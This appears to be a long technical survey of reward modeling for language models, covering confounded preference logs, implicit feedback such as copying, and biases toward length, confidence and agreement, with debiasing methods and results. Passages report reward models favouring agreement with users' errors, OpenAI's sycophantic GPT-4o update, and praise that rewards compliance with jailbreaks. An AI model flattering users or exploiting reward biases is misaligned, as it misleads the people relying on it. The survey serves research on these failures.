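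Literal overlap is impossible for text, because no log contains every prompt with every pair of answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace texts with their features, such as the topic of the prompt or the correctness and tone of the answer. If these features determine the reward, and every combination of them occurs in the log, the log supports predictions about texts it doesn't contain. But developers have no full list of the features, so the model must learn them from the data and may pick up spurious ones.

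The ideal conciseness depends on the task, as the ideal speed depends on the road. For an answer with conciseness z, the reward could be

R = β(z − γ)²,

where β is negative and γ is the ideal, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing. A model that sees the prompt can learn both ideals. However, if people in a hurry want everything short and only ever ask for summaries, the log contains nothing about how they would like their stories.

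### Two good qualities that go together

Overlap can also be present but weak. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers scored on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained the reward models on only the texts and labels, with 15,000 pairs in each training set.

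The training sets differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which made the correlation negative, at −0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of such conflicting pairs in training is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The second column below gives this share.

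| Training correlation | Conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only conflicting pairs, in which the two qualities favor different responses, can show how much each quality counts. On bell-shaped data, a model that wrongly gives both qualities equal weight misranks about 15% of all pairs when the correlation between the qualities is 0, but less than 4% when it is 0.9. At the higher correlation, training therefore does less to correct the mistake, and a test on similar data hardly reveals it, though the model still misranks at least a quarter of the conflicting pairs.

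Accuracy on the reversed data was lower even when the training data had no correlation, probably because rewards differ less when the qualities oppose each other. The correlation caused the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get from the unaltered data. With unlimited data the models could still learn the right weights, since every training set contains some conflicting pairs.

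### Prompts that give away the objective

The second experiment adds the user's aim. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. People ask for assistance in the helpfulness part and try to elicit harmful behavior in the harmlessness part, so a model can predict from the prompt which standard the judge applied.

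To break this link, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of the dataset from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The extended version adds a synthetic label for the other objective to each pair. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the objective matched the prompt type ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

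They compared three reward models, all of which received the judge's objective:

- The **base** model takes the objective as one more input.
- The **two-head** model turns the text into a shared representation, then scores it with a separate small network for each objective.
- The **adversarial** model adds an adversary to the two-head model, as in *DriveDNA*, to remove traces of the objective from the shared representation. The objective stands in for the type of prompt, which a real log would not label.

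The first three columns of results show accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness.

| Share matched in training | Base, mismatched | Two-head, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
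| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The adversary helped most at 80% and 90%, where it added more than 2.5 points to the two-head model's accuracy on mismatched cases. Even at 50%, where the objective carries no information about prompt type, it added 0.8 points, so a small part of the benefit may come from constraining the network in general.

At 100%, all three models stayed below 55%. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. A judge who cares about helpfulness should prefer clear instructions, and one who cares about harmlessness should prefer a refusal. In training, every prompt of this kind came with the harmlessness objective. The base model could ignore the stated objective because it could infer it from the prompt. The two-head model had to use the objective, but its helpfulness head never trained on such a prompt, so its scores there were largely arbitrary. The adversary could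 remove traces of the prompt type from the representation, but it could not supply the missing helpfulness judgments. The motorway-and-town log without its two 5% groups has the same gap.

Ordinary testing would miss the failure. As the matched share rose from 50% to 100%, the adversarial model's accuracy rose by 2.1 points on matched cases but fell by 10.2 points on mismatched cases.

A real log would be harder to correct because it doesn't record what each user wanted, whereas these models received the objective for every comparison. The mismatched tests also rely on the synthetic labels, so they measure agreement with generated judgments rather than with people. For real logs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for reasons or inferring their aims from earlier conversations. They consider intervention more promising, in which developers generate two answers that differ in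 one feature and show them to users with varied aims.

### Aims that the data leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It causes problems even when it is not a confounder. If developers assigned prompts to users at random, the users' preferences would still differ, and the model would have to combine them into one score.

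Siththaranjan and colleagues prove how the Bradley–Terry model combines them. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count,

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where n is the number of possible answers. The Borda count is named after a voting rule and measures how often an answer wins, regardless of how much each win matters to the voter.

Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find other content 1 point more useful, while the remaining 20% gain 10 points from hearing about the grant. Mentioning it raises average usefulness by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But if each user always picks the more useful answer, answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores them lower.

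As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that judges may have applied different standards. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method detected the conflict without information about which objective applied. Penalizing answers with uncertain scores also made the model much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

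A wide distribution doesn't reveal which answer suits the user at hand. For that reason, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, state the context in words and give it to the reward model. If Δ_c is the true difference in reward between two answers in context c, and the system guesses the context ĉ, then

error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|,

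where a hat over Δ marks the model's estimate. The first term is the error the model would make if it knew the context. The second is the cost of guessing the context wrong.

To train for the first term, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of answers appears with two contexts that reverse the preference, which supplies the overlap that a log lacks. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context is a request for facts about nutrition and history, and the other is a request for economic effects.

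Without the context, a reward model matched the correct labels 51.0% of the time, near chance. With the context, it reached 86.7%, and a model fine-tuned on such pairs reached 98.5%. However, Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the preferences easy to judge once the context is known. Real users rarely state their aims so clearly, and when they don't, the second error term remains.

### Silence is not dislike

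Few users compare or rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers therefore look for passive signals, such as whether a user copies an answer or rephrases the request.

Users who are satisfied with a response may not copy it, and how often they do depends on the kind of prompt. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that people often copy good answers to knowledge questions into their documents, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation.

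Suppose users like 60% of the answers they get, both to knowledge questions and in conversation. They copy 80% of the answers they like after a knowledge question, but only 10% in conversation, so they copy 48% of all knowledge answers and 6% of all conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would score the knowledge answers eight times as high, even though users were equally satisfied with both. The effect of the prompt does not cancel because each label applies to a single answer, not to a pair of answers to the same prompt.

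### A correction from search engines

This problem arose earlier in search engines. People click mostly on the top results, partly because they never look at the others. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that users click a result only if they examine it and find it relevant. A result may therefore go unclicked because the user didn't examine it or because they didn't find it relevant.

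Their correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by its propensity, here the probability that the user examined the result. For a new ranking, they estimate the total rank of the relevant results as

Σ rank(y) / p(y),

summed over the clicked results y, where p(y) is the probability of examination at the position where the user originally saw the result. A lower total is better. If users examine the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there counts ten times. On average, ten relevant results in that position produce one click, so the weight restores the right total.

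The estimate is unbiased if every relevant result has some chance of being examined, that chance depends only on recorded information, and the estimated propensities are correct. The first two are the overlap and confounding conditions again. According to *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), the bias grows with (P − P̂)/P̂, where P is the true probability of examination and P̂ is the estimate. If P is 10% and P̂ is 5%, each click counts 20 times instead of 10.

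Joachims and colleagues estimated the propensities with a small experiment in which their search engine randomly swapped results from different positions with the top result. The swaps did not depend on the relevance of the results, so differences in clicks showed the effect of position. They did not have to randomize the results in the rest of the log.

### Estimating which satisfied users stayed silent

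ImplicitRM, the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback*, carries this idea over to chat. It treats a copy as the product

Y = Y* · T,

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. T plays the role of examination in search. A copied answer must have Y* = T = 1. An uncopied answer belongs to one of three groups: liked by a passive user, disliked by an active user, or disliked by a passive user.

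One network estimates p, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the probability that the user is disposed to act. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

In the example with 60% satisfaction, w is 0.12/0.52 = 23% for knowledge questions and 0.54/0.94 = 57% for conversation. ImplicitRM then trains the reward model by counting each uncopied answer as liked with weight w and disliked with weight 1 − w. The same calculation gives training targets for t. ImplicitRM updates both networks and repeats these steps.

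With these weights, the average target for knowledge questions is 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.23 = 0.6. For conversation, it is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.57, also about 0.6, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt disappears.

The paper proves that this training loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. Those probabilities are hard to get right because the log shows only how often people copy, which is the product of p and t. A copying rate of 6% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and 10% of those users copy it, or that 10% like it and 60% of those copy it. Exchanging p and t also leaves the combined loss unchanged, so the copying data cannot determine which network measures approval. Joachims and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with their random swaps. A chat service could ask a random sample of users for explicit ratings, though many might not answer.

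In experiments, ImplicitRM did better than a range of alternatives. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied counts as disliked | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

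Propensity weighting did poorly here because, in this adaptation, it still counted uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM's advantage also held when the reward models were used to train a chatbot. The chatbot's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.926 with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best alternative and 0.838 with the simplest method.

However, the researchers simulated the copying in these experiments, starting from datasets of explicit ratings. The probability of copying depended on whether the answer was truly good, and not on the kind of prompt. They then hid some of the positive feedback at random. The results therefore show that the method works when negative labels are missing, but the experiments don't test the contrast between knowledge questions and conversation that motivated the method.

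Richer signals could help separate approval from the habit of acting. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 people questioned chatbots and judged the answers. A model given these signals predicted which of two answers a person preferred 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models given only the text. The 64% may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the most useful features on the full dataset before cross-validation.

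These signals depend on context as well. The mouse followed the gaze closely in medium and long answers, where people had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. A pointer resting outside a short answer is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone read it.

### What users write next

Users may also react in words, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it, asking for clarification or rephrasing the request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such reactions in two large logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations. In 109 conversations that the researchers labeled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

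Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both logs, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS they were also the least well written, and many were jailbreak attempts. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the chatbot when it did not refuse an inappropriate request. The user's aim thus determined the praise as well as the prompt, as in the medical example, and a model that learned from this praise could learn to comply with harmful requests. But in WildChat, praised answers followed prompts of above-average quality, so praise did not mean the same thing in both logs.

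Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback improves training. One method, KTO, encourages answers that received praise and discourages those that received complaints. In the others, the model imitated new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to random prompts, to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, or to those same prompts with the complaint included. The table shows the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on the longer, harder questions of WildBench.

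| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, criticized prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

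Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but both models scored lower on WildBench than they did with new answers that ignored the complaint and responded to the same prompts. With the LMSYS data, there was the same loss on WildBench and little change on MT-Bench. Most of the overall gain came from imitating a stronger model, since even answers to random prompts helped.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such prompts less closely. If so, its training on vague prompts did not transfer to precise ones. Errors in detecting feedback could also have contributed. On the fully labeled conversations, their automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

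Filtering out noisy feedback is difficult for a related reason. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that when feedback differs greatly from a model's expectations, the model can't distinguish valuable new knowledge from noise. The paper's system therefore trains directly only on groups of feedback close to the model's expectations. For the rest, it trains a separate critic that suggests revisions. This limits the damage from noise, but feedback that matches the model's existing biases would easily qualify for direct training.

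### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

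The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A flattering answer can please a user when they rate it but later prove to be bad advice.

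The company called its explanation an early assessment, and other changes in the update, such as better use of memory, may have contributed. Neither account breaks the ratings down by user or type of prompt, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from people who wrote prompts to get agreement and how much came from a general liking for praise.

Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Random assignment is an intervention, so differences between users don't explain the result. But the test measured success by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If ratings favor agreeable answers, the same bias affects both the training and the test.

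The clearest warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such qualitative judgments, even when A/B tests look good.

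## Length and other surface features in language reward models

When a reward model compares two chatbot answers to the same prompt, any bonus for the type of prompt cancels because both answers receive it, but bonuses for length, bold text, a confident tone or agreement with the user remain because these features can differ between the answers. Matched comparisons therefore offer no protection against rewarding these features, although they help to expose a road-type error in a driving log.

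Researchers can create many of the comparisons that a log lacks, because a language model can rewrite an answer in seconds. This is harder with driving, since nobody can repeat a recorded drive with only one thing changed.

### Why longer answers win more often

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Length alone is a much weaker predictor here than in the motorway-and-town log, where the road gave 90% accuracy. But reward models trained on these preference datasets still produce rewards that correlate strongly with length.

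Part of the link between surface features and preference is legitimate. An answer that covers more of the question or shows its working usually needs more words. Headings and lists can make a long answer easier to follow, and agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right. A reward model should therefore ignore length when quality is equal, but its scores can still correlate with length overall.

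Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how much weight training gives to such a feature. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score is based on how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it since training began. When score differences are small, the feature weights θ satisfy

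Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where μ contains the average differences between winners and losers, Σ contains the average products of those differences, and β controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. Take two features, quality and length, and scale each so that its average squared difference is 1. The weight on length is then

θ_length = (2/β) (μ_length − ρ μ_quality) / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the average product of the two differences.

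Suppose ρ is 0.5 and winners are better by 0.6 on average. If winners are also longer by 0.3, their quality fully accounts for the extra length, and length gets no weight. If they are longer by 0.4, perhaps because judges like long answers, length gets a quarter of the weight of quality. Developers can create a bias against long answers if they balance the data so that winners and losers have the same average length. In this example, the weight on length becomes negative and half as large as the weight on quality.

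Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on a spurious feature is nonzero for almost all values of μ and Σ, and that more data from the same source does not remove it. The exception is more plausible than "almost all" suggests. The weight is zero when judges consider only quality, the model measures quality exactly, and length rises in proportion to quality. A length bias lasts only if at least one of these conditions fails, for example because judges like length or the model measures quality with error.

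### Biases that remained in 2026

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models often scored longer answers higher even when they were no more helpful, and Sharma and colleagues found that the models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones. Developers responded with length penalties, separate scores for length and quality, and more carefully selected data.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the biases had persisted. They examined four recent reward models, all at or near the state of the art, and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa.

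For the length test, Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to grade-school math questions with correct ones. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. The older model did no better than chance with concise correct answers but often chose the verbose ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The balancing effect in the formula is one possible explanation.

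All five models also gave higher scores to confident answers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the one that expressed no doubt scored higher.

To test agreement, the researchers added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. They used only questions that the reward model had judged correctly without the suggestion, so an ideal model would agree with a suggestion exactly when it was correct.

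| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A chatbot trained with any of these reward models could earn reward by agreeing with users' mistakes. User ratings may have encouraged flattery in the GPT-4o update in a similar way.

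Fein and colleagues also found two biases that they describe as new in reward models. An answer's position in a list affected its chance of being chosen, and scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Most of the tests used questions with a checkable answer, so the biases may be larger or smaller in open-ended conversation.

### Splitting the representation

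CausalRM, the method that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not require a list of suspect features. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h. An encoder then divides the information in h into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the reward. The encoder minimizes

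L(preference) + λ₁ L(reconstruction) − λ₂ L(adversary) + information penalties.

The reconstruction term requires the two parts together to preserve h. The adversary is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The information penalties limit how much information each part can carry. In *DriveDNA*, by contrast, the adversary was meant to remove traces of the car from the representation that the model used.

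This loss does not identify which features are causes. If longer answers win more often, length helps the adversary, so training pushes the encoder to move length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term then favors putting it in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Only the information penalty on the causal part counteracts this.

The method still worked well in a test with a planted cue. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones in a dialogue dataset. A model that used only this phrase to rank answers, and broke ties at random, would rank 80% of the training pairs correctly. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of both winners and losers, so it didn't indicate which answer had won.

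| Reward model | Accuracy without the planted phrase | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

If the phrase was added to each test answer independently, a standard model that always followed it when only one answer had it would score about 62%. The actual score of 59.2% is consistent with the model relying almost entirely on the phrase. InfoRM, which has an information penalty but doesn't split the representation, avoided most of the loss, so the penalty may also explain part of CausalRM's success.

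On math solutions, CausalRM's average reward hardly changed with length, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. When Yang and colleagues trained policies on the rewards, average accuracy on two familiar math benchmarks was 74.0% with CausalRM, 67.8% with the standard reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative.

### Correcting a trained model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Fein and colleagues instead remove a bias from its internal representation. For length, they subtract the average representation of concise correct answers from that of verbose correct answers, which gives a direction p of length 1. The corrected representation is

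h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the corrected representation has no component along p.

The length correction was tested with best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers per prompt, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. On math questions, it raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

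The method did not work for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. The strength of a correction also matters. With α = 1, a correction for expressed confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct individual neurons instead of a direction. Their method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the prompt. It then sets each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median value.

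Among other tests, Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A bias toward length or formatting helps on the Easy split, where the correct answer has the richer style, but not on the Hard split, where the incorrect answer does. They also used the reward models to choose training data for a Llama chatbot, then measured how often its answers beat those of a reference model on AlpacaEval. The table gives this win rate with and without an adjustment for length.

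| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Win rate, length-adjusted | Win rate, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 44.5% | 40.2% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 41.9% | 50.1% |
| FsfairX | none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% |

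The simple length penalty improved scores on the Hard split more than CIRM did, but it lowered the unadjusted win rate. CIRM raised both win rates, but it had little effect on RM-Bench and lowered FsfairX's score on the Hard split. The chatbots' average answer length differed by less than 1% from their average without correction, so shorter answers do not explain their improvement. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the results for FsfairX may depend on how many neurons the method selected, which differed greatly between the two reward models.

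### Adding pairs with no winner

Moya and colleagues change the training data. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features, and choose the "winner" at random. If m is the difference in score between the two answers, the average loss over both possible labels is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. Since the answers are equally good, only surface features can make their scores differ, so training reduces the weight on those features.

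In their simplified model, ties reduce this weight to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s²)

of its original size, where α is the share of ordinary comparisons, λ is the variance of the surface features in those comparisons, and s² is their variance in the ties. If a quarter of the data are ties with five times the usual variance, at most 38% of the weight remains. If the ties vary no more than ordinary comparisons do, up to 75% remains.

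Researchers tested ties on a small Llama model that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better choice, but details such as building age and lobby size predicted it almost perfectly in training. They then removed or reversed this correlation.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
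| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Greater contrast clearly helped in the reversed test. The last model did better with a reversed correlation than with none, which is odd because a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well on both. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have led the model to penalize those details slightly.

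In another experiment, a small neural network was about 25% accurate when the correlation was reversed, whether it was trained on 2,000 or 128,000 ordinary comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the data, its accuracy reached about 70%.

The method depends on someone recognizing when two answers are equally good. A reader of the team's account, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), objected that developers may know only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. The team agreed that ties can't correct errors in that careful judgment, but said training on ties can still reduce reliance on what impresses a hasty judge. Developers also don't need to know which surface features are misleading, as long as the tied answers differ in them.

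A tie provides no training signal if the model already gives both answers the same score, because the loss is at its minimum. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks the ties with the largest score differences. With 500 ties, this raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 74.6% with randomly picked ties to 92.1% in a hotel task. In a task where emojis predicted which answer was safer, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.4%.

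The team could make exact or near-exact ties for these tests by replacing hotel details or deleting emojis. Applying the method to everyday preference data requires rewrites that preserve quality, and producing them reliably is still an open problem.

### Giving some comparisons more weight

Preference datasets usually have overlap between quality and length. If the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time, it still loses many comparisons. Wang and colleagues reweight the comparisons already in a dataset.

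They first train a reward model on the original data, then estimate how extra weight on each comparison would affect the model's errors on RM-Bench. This effect is called a susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, ℓ is the loss on a single training comparison and L is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If versions that do better on a particular comparison also tend to do better on the Hard split, χ is negative, and giving that comparison more weight should reduce the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues calculate weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrain the model with them.

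| Training data | Easy | Normal (same style) | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard split and fell by 14.0 on the Easy split. It also fell slightly on answers with the same style, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The change is useful if style often misleads the reward model in practice, as it may when a policy learns to exploit the model's reliance on style.

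The reweighting also made performance collapse on harmless prompts that a safe chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed this with a further experiment. They then set a separate target for each subject area. This version gained 10.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard split and lost only 5.6 on its Easy split, but it also lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The loss on a different benchmark is a reason for caution because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test.

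The weights also reduced the bias in smaller and larger models of the same family, without being recalculated. This suggests that they reflect something about the data and not only about one model.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add training examples that show what quality is, rather than making surface features uninformative. Their method, Crome, asks a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version as preferred. These pairs resemble the anchor and changed clips in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, but the language model creates them, so they don't have to be found in a log.

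Rewriting can still change surface features, because a clearer or more complete answer may also be longer. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions. Neither answer in a pair is then relevant, so Crome labels the pair a tie and uses the same loss as tie training. This teaches the model to ignore differences in length and style without anyone having to list them.

However, neither of the tied answers addresses the question, so a reward model could learn to ignore length only in such cases and continue to reward it otherwise. Srivastava and colleagues provide indirect evidence against this, since adding ties to the rewritten pairs improved results on both of their main benchmarks.

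The table compares Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral comparisons. All the models are Bradley–Terry reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the scores come from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
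| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, while RRM did better on difficult chat. In a version that compares two answers directly, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

Srivastava and colleagues then tested best-of-N selection, using GPT-4 to compare the answers each reward model chose. With four candidates per prompt, Crome's choice beat the standard model's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. The growing margin is encouraging because more candidates give a reward model more chances to pick an answer with an unusual flaw.

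Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes that changing a real quality doesn't change the surface features, which fails when a more complete answer needs more words. It also depends on the language model that writes its examples, but replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller open model still gave better average results than RRM.

### When a length penalty produces overconfidence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias can strengthen others. The formula for DPO weights shows how this can happen. Suppose winners exceed losers by an average of 0.3 in both length and formatting, the squared differences each average 1, and the product of the two differences averages 0.5. Ignoring quality and the constant 2/β, each feature gets a weight of 0.2. Forcing the weight on length to zero raises the weight on formatting to 0.3, because formatting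 then accounts for preferences that length had helped explain.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect by training a small Llama chatbot with reinforcement learning. The reward was

R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where R is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B and tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. They used three values of λ and trained four chatbots with each.

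| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbots became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only those would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same as before training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

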